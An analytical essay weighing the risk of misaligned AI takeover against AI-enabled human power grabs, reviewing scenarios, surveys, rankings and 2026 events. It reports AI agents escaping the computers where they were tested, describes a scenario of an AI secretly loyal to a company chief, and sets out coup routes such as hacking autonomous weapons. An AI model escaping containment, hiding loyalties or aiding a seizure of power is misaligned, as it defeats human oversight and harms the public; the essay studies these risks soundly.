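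In these exercises, participants play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves, and try to act as their characters realistically would. The team has run about 100 of them. Most begin a few months before AI can automate AI research and cover about a year. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the players usually race each other, let the AI improve itself and put it in charge of more and more, until it could easily take over if it were misaligned. The person playing the AI decides whether it is misaligned. If it is aligned, the remaining question is who controls it. In one such game, the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

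The games provide some evidence that people under competitive pressure would hand over a lot of control, though the participants may not behave like real presidents. They provide almost no evidence about whether misaligned takeover is more likely than dictatorship, because one of the players decides that.

### A company chief who becomes dictator

No single person ends up in charge in either version of AI 2027. In October 2025 the same group published a scenario in which one does, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which draws heavily on Forethought's coup report. It rests on four assumptions:

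- Developers solve alignment in time, so the most advanced AI has the goals they intend it to have.
- It remains hard to check what an AI's goals are, so nobody notices that it is loyal to the wrong person.
- One company in one country has a commanding lead.
- The head of that company is hungry for power and takes it when he can.

The group acknowledges some tension between the assumptions about alignment and checking. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how its developers could be sure they gave it the right ones. Holding both assumptions is nevertheless fairly common inside the leading AI companies. The group itself thinks developers may well fail to solve alignment in time.

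In the story, the chief executive founded his company to cure diseases and solve climate change. He fears that the government will push him aside once it understands what AI can do, so he makes the company's AI secretly loyal to himself. A committee of officials and executives later takes charge of the company and thinks it controls the AI, but the AI works for him. Rival American projects lose their computing power to his, and the AI spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces. He could stage a coup but chooses not to. A president remains in office and Congress still passes laws, but the chief executive makes the real decisions, like a shogun alongside a powerless emperor. The population is prosperous and at peace. The group warns that such a dictatorship could turn out much worse, even genocidal.

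The members' guesses of 2% to 20% for such a dictator assume that no AI takeover happens. If the chance of an AI takeover is 35%, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of avoiding one is 65%:

0.65 × 2% = 1.3%

0.65 × 20% = 13%

The overall chance of a dictator from an AI company is therefore 1.3% to 13%. The result depends on the assumed chance of AI takeover, and the risk share depends on it even more:

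| Assumed chance of AI takeover | Overall chance of a company chief becoming dictator | His share of the two risks combined |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8% to 8% | 1% to 12% |
| 35% | 1.3% to 13% | 4% to 27% |
| 10% | 1.8% to 18% | 15% to 64% |

The table keeps the 2% to 20% range fixed for simplicity. The group thinks a chief executive is less likely to seize power if alignment is so hard that solving it takes a government-led slowdown, because officials would then be watching the company closely. A number near the lower end is therefore probably more appropriate for someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 60% because alignment is hard. The group's members may also disagree about the chance of AI takeover, in which case a single percentage won't convert all of their guesses correctly.

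The total probability of human takeover could be higher than 13%, because that estimate covers only a chief executive acting alone. The group says the figure would be larger if it included several people seizing power together. The estimate also excludes a takeover by a head of state in the United States or China, or by the committee in AI 2027.

However, the group expects that a government that took the danger seriously could prevent this kind of takeover, and considerably more easily than it could prevent misalignment. Like Filan, it also thinks fear of misalignment might deter a plotter.

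The detailed plot is much less likely than the 2% to 20% might suggest, because it is only one of many ways a chief executive could become dictator. If no AI takeover happens and the other three assumptions (hard-to-check loyalties, a single leader and a power-hungry chief) each have an independent 50% chance of being true, there is only a 12.5% chance that all three hold, and the plan would still have to work. Each further detail, such as who wins the 2028 election, makes the exact story less probable but easier to imagine. People who judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The group warns policymakers not to anchor too heavily on its scenario, and forecasters have the same reason to be careful.

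### Ten endings without odds

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried to cover the possibilities more systematically. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) combined expert consultation with morphological analysis, a method that lists the possible values of each uncertain factor and looks for combinations that make sense together. The two most important factors were whether AI that automates research would lead to rapid progress or progress would level off, and whether one actor would dominate advanced AI or several would compete. Together with some additional factors, these produced five scenarios with two endings each.

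The "Plateau" scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* depends on the result of one huge training run. If the run disappoints, investors lose interest, but cheap and useful AI spreads widely and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model that anyone can download. People remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Governments then ban the open release of large models, and small businesses have to buy protection from the companies that keep theirs closed.

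In "Big AI", the United States restricts open models in response to a series of deepfake crises, and investors also demand closed ones. A few firms come to dominate the market. In one ending, their AI agents drive economic growth while workers are left behind. In the other, called "Silicon blackmail", the firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. Restricting open models is a safety measure that makes misuse harder, but it also contributes to the oligarchic outcome by removing a source of competition.

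The Centre lists centralised power among its five main lessons and worries particularly about the European Union. If foreign companies own the best models, chips and data centres, Europe could lose much of its economic security and sovereignty even if no government is overthrown. That loss alone would not meet most definitions of extreme power concentration.

The study doesn't give a probability for each ending. The Centre chose its scenarios partly because they were varied and thought-provoking, so that policymakers could test a policy against very different futures. The number of endings, out of ten, that involve concentrated power is therefore little evidence of how likely it is, especially since the study used centralisation as one of the two main factors to generate them. The five scenarios also still include "Plateau", in which progress has stalled by late 2026, although events have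 gone against it. In July 2026, Kokotajlo pointed out that the length of the coding tasks AI completes on its own seemed to be growing even faster than exponentially.

The study is also not entirely independent of AI 2027. The Centre for Future Generations gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project thanks Juijn for his comments on its story about the chief executive. All three works raise similar concerns partly because the people who wrote them talked to one another.

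### A plan meant to avoid both dangers

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a third long scenario, *AI 2040*, this time about what people should do. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The group calls this Plan A. The alternatives are to sabotage China's AI projects (Plan B), to slow down only as far as America's lead allows (Plan C), to race (Plan D), or to shut down AI development (Plan S).

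Axios' *First look* (2026) listed concentrated power in countries and companies next to loss of control among the problems the plan is meant to reduce. Kokotajlo still ranks loss of control first and power concentration second, ahead of a third world war, mass unemployment and misuse by terrorists or other weak actors. He told 80,000 Hours that AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. He saw "a very real chance" that American democracy would end. He found the state of alignment a bit worse, and that of governance better, than he had expected a year or two earlier. His group's greater attention to power concentration therefore doesn't come from growing confidence in alignment, as Davidson's partly did.

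Plan A has four main elements, and most of them address both dangers:

- Governments ban intelligence explosions, in which AI automates AI research and each generation speeds up the next. This gives researchers time to solve alignment. It also prevents a company or country that is six months ahead from gaining an overwhelming advantage.
- AI developers publish how they train their models. Outside scientists can then find dangerous flaws, and anyone can look for secret loyalties.
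- Several companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so no single person or group commands all the most capable AI.
- If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since it began, so that neither can use it to race ahead.

By the mid-2030s in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest receive an income from a "citizens' dividend". The dividend is funded by the proceeds of limiting growth in computing power and robots. Kokotajlo hopes it will preserve some of the economic power people would otherwise lose with their wages. He also wants citizens to have honest AI advisers that help them notice when they are losing influence.

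He doesn't claim that all this would be enough. When Rodriguez asked whether public transparency would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, he said it wouldn't by itself. He says power would be less concentrated than under the other plans for building superintelligence, but he doesn't promise that it would be less concentrated than it is today. He accepts that a complete shutdown might limit the concentration of power better, but worries that it wouldn't last.

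Some critics think Plan A would give governments too much power. Séb Krier, who once worked for the UK government, objected that it lets states decide which research to permit and how much computing power people may use. He pointed out that the worst abuses in history have more often come from states than from companies. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the US government can already see what happens in data centres and take control of an AI company, and that publishing the same information would let the public and other countries see it too.

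This is a good answer to the charge that the plan creates new surveillance, but it doesn't fully answer Krier, because transparency protects people only if they can still act on what they learn. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a member of the team conceded that the two governments could begin with Plan A and later switch to a more authoritarian version, but argued that the alternatives have the same weakness.

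Davidson raised a different problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. While the agreement holds back improvements in software, the world keeps building computers, and total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would therefore take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times faster). A country that secretly broke the agreement might have superintelligence before anyone could respond.

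The plan relies on the threat of mutual destruction to prevent this. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. A country with nuclear weapons refrains from attacking because it fears retaliation. But if the United States broke the agreement, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy factories and robots so that the Americans couldn't quickly rebuild, and the two countries could wreck most of their economies. Davidson leans towards limiting computing power first and allowing slow progress in software, because it would be easier to add computers later than to persuade people to destroy them.

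Davidson also worries about who would win if the agreement collapsed, because Plan A would bring China much closer to the United States in computing power and software. He thinks a decisive Chinese lead would probably result in a single global dictator, which he considers the worst possible case of power concentration. He still expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI takeover much more than it increases the chance of Chinese dominance, and he is sympathetic to it overall. If he is right, Plan A could reduce the total danger while increasing the share that comes from human takeover.

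His objection is more serious the less dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if the default risk of extinction were only 10%, and no intelligence explosion would otherwise have happened, a failed agreement could be far more dangerous than no agreement.

Plan A is a recommendation, but the story around it is partly a forecast, which confuses many readers. Ngo called it an optimistic forecast and complained that it was hard to tell which parts the group wanted and which it had included for realism. Kokotajlo admits that this could have been clearer. He says the main proposals are recommendations and nearly everything else is a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted them. For example, he expects Americans to vote themselves a larger dividend than they give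 to foreigners, although he would prefer equal payments in the long run.

The group's members put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at between 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo recalled a figure of roughly 15% for "total catastrophe" even if they do, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, the two estimates imply only a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. The 15% figure doesn't show how much of the danger comes from misaligned AI and how much from people. Kokotajlo hopes others will improve on the plan, but he expects what actually happens to be worse.

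## 2025 and 2026: what surveys and organisations put first

Only a few small groups produced the coup report and the branching scenarios, so those works don't show how many others in the field had come to share their concerns. Surveys, rankings of global problems and company policies give a better idea, but most of them record what people want to do about each danger rather than how likely they think it is.

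### The survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports people trying to do as much good as they can, holds a small summit for leaders in the existential risk field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, raised by nine people who gave 70% or more. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

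The survey didn't ask respondents to divide that total among causes. It asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each of several problems than they already were, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, got the highest average score, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Misaligned takeover averaged −0.14, which is close to no change.

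That second average combines respondents who disagreed about when AGI will arrive. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033. Those whose date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards putting more resources into work on misaligned takeover, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards putting in fewer. People with earlier dates also tended to give a higher probability of catastrophe, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). Perhaps people who expect AGI in 2029 fear that alignment researchers are running out of time, while those who expect it in 2040 think a growing field will probably cope. The average might have been positive if a few more people with early dates had attended the summit.

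Respondents also disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One wouldn't count a future in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, which excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

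It is also unclear whether a dictatorship would count. A human dictator with a robot army would disempower nearly everyone, but a human would still be in charge. Some respondents may therefore have left human takeover out of their probability and then asked for more work on it a few questions later. The 25% reasonably summarises how worried this group was, but it can't be divided among the causes.

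### Why a neglected risk can deserve more money and still be less likely

The case for giving a risk more resources depends on how much good the next researcher or the next million dollars would do. That depends partly on the size of the risk and partly on how many people already work on it. 80,000 Hours' career guide chapter *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while only tens work on each of many other AI risks.

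Suppose misaligned takeover has a 20% probability and 1,000 people working on it, while human takeover has a 5% probability and 30 people working on it. Suppose also that doubling the number of people working on either problem would reduce its probability by a tenth.

| | Misaligned takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 5% |
| People added to double the workforce | 1,000 | 30 |
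| Reduction in probability | 2 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Reduction per person added | 0.002 points | about 0.017 points |

With these invented numbers, each new person does about eight times as much good working on human takeover as on misaligned takeover, even though misaligned takeover is four times as likely. Someone who believed these numbers would answer "more" for human takeover and perhaps "less" for misaligned takeover, which is roughly the pattern in the survey.

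Some respondents' comments suggest they reasoned this way. One considered all the problems extremely important and said the answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Another wanted more work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. A third expected national security agencies to deal with AI-assisted bioterrorism but thought outsiders would have to work on authoritarian rule, because those agencies were a likely source of it. All three are sensible reasons to move resources, and none requires believing that a human takeover has become more likely.

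### Who was in the room

One critic, commenting on the published results, thought the summit had selected people who already shared a cluster of beliefs, and estimated that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Before the event, well-known members of the community had written memos urging more work on human takeover, and the organisers put these memos on the reading list. The critic worried that a poll of people who had just read them would be presented as agreement among the field's leaders.

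The organiser accepted that the guests were a particular group, which he considered fair for an event about existential risk. He confirmed that the agenda included talks on human takeover and that some people had answered after seeing it, but he didn't think the reading had influenced them much. The organisers had recommended some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and those arguing for more attention to the dangers of aligned AI did very well. He thought many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading any memos, though he didn't have full data. He ran the survey partly because he had heard disagreements about how the community was dividing its resources.

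The votes are good evidence of the idea's popularity only at the summit, because the voters were the same people who took the survey. Another commenter named five groups that he thought the critic's description left out, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Better representation of the first two groups would probably have raised the score for misaligned takeover, since both are especially worried about losing control of AI.

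The wording may have affected the scores too. The critic suspected that some people answered "more" for nearly every problem, as if the whole field could grow, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to answer "less" for some problems to fund others. People who assumed a fixed budget may have scored misaligned takeover negatively only because it already received the most money. The critic therefore found its score of −0.14 unsurprising, although the organisers had called it perhaps the most surprising result for this audience.

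In the comments, however, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. That is higher than the median respondent's figure for extinction or disempowerment from any cause over 75 years. He also mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about the consequences of a takeover. Greenblatt expects it to kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and thinks there is a 25% chance that it leads to human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying the two probabilities (35% × 25%) gives about a 9% chance of a takeover in the next decade that leads to extinction.

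Shlegeris called AI takeover the main reason he expects massive loss of life in the next ten years. He didn't give a figure for human takeover, so we don't know how he would divide the risk between the two. But his estimate shows that misaligned takeover had not become a minor concern among specialists by 2026, even if many of them wanted additional funding to go elsewhere.

### How 80,000 Hours divided its top problem

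80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and for years it discussed them together. In 2022 it published an article by Benjamin Hilton on preventing an AI-related catastrophe. Hilton guessed that there was around a 10% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years, but he was open to the true figure being as low as 0.5% or much higher than 50%. He mentioned that people might cause harm deliberately and that AI might worsen conflicts between countries, but he focused mainly on misaligned AI seeking power.

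In April 2025, the same month as Forethought's coup report, 80,000 Hours published a separate profile called *AI-enabled power grabs*. Two months later it rearranged its whole list of pressing problems. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that misaligned AI was still very pressing, but that more issues had "come into view" as AI advanced. The organisation placed power grabs near the top and added gradual disempowerment to its emerging priorities, which were more speculative.

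Before adding the concern about dictators, 80,000 Hours had listed the similar "risks of stable totalitarianism" as an emerging challenge. The new profile focused on how AI could help someone seize power, and included small groups whose rule might not be totalitarian in the usual sense. In October 2025, Hadshar's expanded version, under the broader title "Extreme power concentration", also covered oligarchy without a coup.

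The misalignment article, by contrast, became narrower. Zershaaneh Qureshi announced a replacement for Hilton's article that covered only power-seeking AI and used recent experiments where the old one had relied mostly on theory. By July 2026 the 80,000 Hours website listed power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration as its first two core problems, and still listed gradual disempowerment as an emerging priority.

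The new order therefore reflects several changes. 80,000 Hours gave human takeover a more prominent place, but it also split one broad article into narrower ones and widened its idea of power concentration. A reader who compared only the headings from 2022 and 2026 could easily mistake these changes for a shift in probability.

The ranking favours neglected problems, so it doesn't measure probability either. 80,000 Hours says that if everyone followed its advice, it would have to write a completely different list. Staff and outside advisers contribute their own rankings, and one staff member decides how to combine them. The organisation is "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in at least some ways.

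When it made the change, 80,000 Hours said it wasn't sure how likely or severe power grabs could be. Because so few people worked on the problem, it thought joining them might be even more important than working on AI takeover. It also acknowledged that the problem might look less pressing after more study, or might add little danger if the world dealt with the other problems on the list.

The later advice from 80,000 Hours was also cautious. In a profile for the organisation, Hadshar still called power-seeking AI its "top rated problem" and recommended that most people keep power concentration in mind instead of working on it directly, since badly executed plans could backfire. For example, stricter government oversight might stop a company's chief executive from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Publishing details of how a coup could work might also give ideas to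 someone who wanted to stage one.

80,000 Hours was even less certain about gradual disempowerment, the danger described by Kulveit and colleagues. In its short profile of the problem, it said it was very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, partly because they are hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI. That uncertainty may explain why gradual disempowerment is lower on the list.

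None of the newer profiles replaces Hilton's 10% with a new estimate. In *Loss of control*, the current misalignment profile, 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain and reports other people's estimates. For instance, reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI put the chance that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at anywhere from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Carlsmith's own estimate rose from 5% to more than 10%. Misaligned takeover could still have become a smaller share of the total risk he estimates, if his estimate for human takeover rose faster.

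A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, went further than 80,000 Hours. In response to Hadshar's profile, the grantmaker said that power concentration seemed at least as great a risk as AI takeover, and doubted that the field's historical focus on misalignment had held up. The grantmaker hoped to see ten times as many people working usefully on power concentration by 2027. People who wanted to move into the area could apply to the grantmaker's team for funding.

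However, these endorsements are not independent. 80,000 Hours takes advice from both Forethought and Coefficient Giving, its largest funder. Hadshar co-wrote Forethought's coup report and then the 80,000 Hours profile. People in this network may well be right, but counting the report, the ranking and the grantmaker's support as three separate confirmations would overstate how widely specialists agree.

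### What AI companies say about concentrated power

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses five kinds of danger: AI systems that act against people, individuals who use AI to cause mass destruction, people or states that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects that are hard to foresee. He was most worried about the Chinese Communist Party seizing power with AI, but he also named democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. The essay treats misaligned AI and human takeover as separate major dangers, but it doesn't divide a total probability between them.

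In the same month, Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model Claude. The document, which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Like the coup report, it stresses that usurpers have always needed many helpers. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help them, as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution lists a few things Claude must never do, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society and helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties.

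Under the constitution, Claude should consider in less extreme cases whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These tests are useful for fraud or a secret plot, but they are harder to apply in the constitutional crisis Davidson described, when a president and a court each claim to be following the law.

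The constitution also places only limited constraints on the people who control training. It covers Claude models for general use, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal AI could train one on different instructions. A published rule at least gives employees and auditors something definite to check the company's conduct against, and makes it harder for the company to claim later that it hadn't considered the danger.

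Company statements like these are weak evidence that opinions changed after 2023. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power", and its founders had argued about an AI dictatorship the year before. Companies also have reasons to discuss some dangers more than others. Anthropic, for example, competes with Chinese developers, and warnings about China's government support the case for limiting those developers' access to advanced chips. More recently, Anthropic turned a general promise into instructions for its models, but a company could do that without believing that a coup had become more likely.

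### Probabilities by cause

Davidson and a few others have given separate numbers for human takeover and misaligned takeover, but no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked experts for separate probabilities of existential catastrophe from misaligned takeover, human takeover and gradual disempowerment. The closest study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked about a much milder kind of catastrophe.

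Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical and cost-effective ones.

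| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Adding the reported fall of eight percentage points to the remaining 9% gives about 17% for misalignment, almost the same as the estimate for power centralisation. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, so the one-point gap does not show which is more likely.

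The categories also differ from those in the takeover debate. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality, which could happen without anyone gaining unchecked power. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that could deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or misalignment. Some of the risk of misaligned takeover therefore belongs in both the first and fourth rows of the table. Adding the rows would count the same catastrophe several times, so dividing one row by the total would not give its share of the risk.

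The threshold for a catastrophe was low compared with extinction, at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, about 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. Global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in" also qualified, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths. They contrast their results with forecasting tournaments that gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. One of those tournaments set its threshold at 800 million deaths. The forecasts came from different people, so the thresholds may not explain the whole difference, but the survey's low threshold is a reason not to quote the 18% as the probability of an AI dictatorship.

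The rows are also hard to compare because the differences between them partly reflect who answered. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each one. Those who study a particular risk, such as power centralisation or misalignment, may be unusually worried about it.

One question avoided this problem by asking everyone to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Misalignment wasn't in the top five. This is the best sign in the study that a broad group of specialists took concentrated power at least as seriously as misaligned AI. But the study covered only the period to 2030. The median respondent at the Summit didn't expect an even chance of AGI until 2033, and anyone who agreed would expect most of the danger of a misaligned takeover to come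 after the study period. Economic and political power could become more concentrated well before then.

The experts expected practical measures to reduce both dangers, but thought power centralisation would remain slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe. One of them called it perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it, and technical fixes alone can't easily reverse that. This reasoning applies more to a slow accumulation of wealth and influence than to a sudden coup, which a test for secret loyalties might prevent.

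The study has no earlier edition with the same questions, so it can't show whether experts would have ranked power centralisation lower in 2020. The 2020 survey covered shares of existential risk and grouped would-be dictators with other kinds of misuse, so the two sets of answers can't be converted into each other.

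## 2025 and 2026: what events showed about each kind of risk

The Summit survey and the Delphi study both recorded specialists' opinions before April 2026. From that month on, companies held back models they considered dangerous, Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court, and AI agents escaped from the computers where their makers were testing them.

An event should raise someone's estimate of a risk only if it was more likely in a world where the risk is high than in one where it is low. Suppose a forecaster gives misaligned takeover a 10% chance and thinks a certain incident is twice as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't. When the incident happens, she should raise her estimate to about 18%. If she thinks it was equally likely either way, she should stay at 10%, however alarming it was.

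### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase could use it to repair their own software before attackers had anything similar. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much the model helped people find flaws in practice.

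This was a mild case of exclusive access, one of the three developments that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought would make a coup easier. In one route they describe, plotters launch a cyberattack on a country's autonomous weapons at the decisive moment of a constitutional crisis, disabling some and taking control of others. A model that finds and exploits flaws by itself reduces the number of skilled hackers such an attack would need. But armies still consist mostly of people, so plotters couldn't yet take power just by hacking the machines.

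The case also shows that a private company can decide, by its own criteria, who gets a strategically important ability first. Anthropic used that freedom to help defenders, and nobody has suggested that it had another aim. The restriction didn't last long. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, which Anthropic's head of product management called a "deliberately more conservative" launch. By August, OpenAI was slowing the release of one of its own models for similar reasons. Within about four months, then, a second company's capabilities had come close enough for it to face the same decision.

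Meanwhile, the US government was setting up a voluntary review of the most capable models before their release. Companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models. A review could stop a company from hiding a dangerous ability, but it might also let officials use that ability early. According to the coup report, heads of state are at least as worrying as chief executives.

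Mythos is good evidence for the coup report's assumption that exclusive access will happen, at least for short periods, but poor evidence about whether anyone would abuse that access. Nobody appears to have changed a published probability of a coup because of Mythos.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic sought assurances that the US military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. Anthropic asked the full court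 to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

Davidson had argued that a president could demand obedient AI and that a handful of companies would be in a weak position to refuse. Anthropic's dispute with the government is the closest thing so far to a test of that argument, and it partly supports him. Anthropic tried to limit two uses that matter a great deal for a coup, and the government penalised it, which other developers will have noticed.

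The dispute also has an innocent explanation. Governments don't normally let a tank's manufacturer decide where the army may drive it, and an administration could object to a supplier's veto without wanting to use AI against its own citizens. Since an ordinary government might well have behaved the same way, the dispute is better evidence of companies' bargaining power than of anyone's intentions.

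The appeals court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. People who worry about secret loyalties share this concern, because a supplier that can change how military AI behaves could make it serve the supplier. A government that takes this risk seriously will be harder for a company's chief executive to deceive. The ruling therefore gives a forecaster some reason to lower her estimate for a coup by a company and raise it for a coup by a president, and her estimate of the total risk may hardly change. The August judgment is a small reason for optimism about both, since a court was still willing to rule against the executive branch.

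### How quickly others catch up

A monopoly on powerful AI is hard to keep if everyone else can soon afford it too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost fell even faster for some abilities. In less than eighteen months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

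In late 2026, the best open-weight models were also only months behind the leading companies' public models. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and nobody can switch them off remotely. If a government or company denied its opponents access to the best AI, the opponents could still use a model that had been close to the best earlier in the year.

These trends make a lasting monopoly less likely, but they do less to prevent a quick seizure of power. Plotters need an advantage only until they have won, and falling prices show how soon other people can afford older AI. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) suggests that six months of fully automated AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, nearly a decade ago. A rival six months behind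 would then lag by about a decade of progress at the past rate. Today's short gaps are therefore reassuring only if AI research doesn't speed up that much.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how large a company's lead is, because the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they have released. Safety delays can widen the gap between the two. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Such a delay protects the public from a flawed model, but it also extends the time when only the company has it.

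However, companies may not be able to keep their lead secret. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports Christiano saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. Better security could take six to twelve months, and he wanted developers to stop improving their algorithms until they had it. Weak security makes it harder for an American executive to keep exclusive access to an AI, but it could also give that AI to a foreign government, which is the greater concern for people who, like Amodei, worry most about the Chinese Communist Party.

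### Young workers and the share of income that goes to employees

Kulveit and colleagues recommended tracking labour's share of the economy as a sign of gradual disempowerment. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). Kulveit and colleagues gave labour's usual share of GDP as 60%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because measures of labour's share often include part of what self-employed people earn.

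Workers' pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. If national income grows from 100 to 104 while employees' share falls from 50.5% to 49.6%, their pay still rises from 50.5 to about 51.6. The share can also fall without AI replacing anyone, for example if the companies that sell chips and computing power make unusually large profits. The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts a falling share, but so many other things affect the share that this decline should change a forecaster's estimate only slightly.

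Studies of employment are more direct evidence of whether AI is replacing people, and their results are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But they don't describe a general loss of work, and their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that the total number of people employed had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that have little to do with AI.

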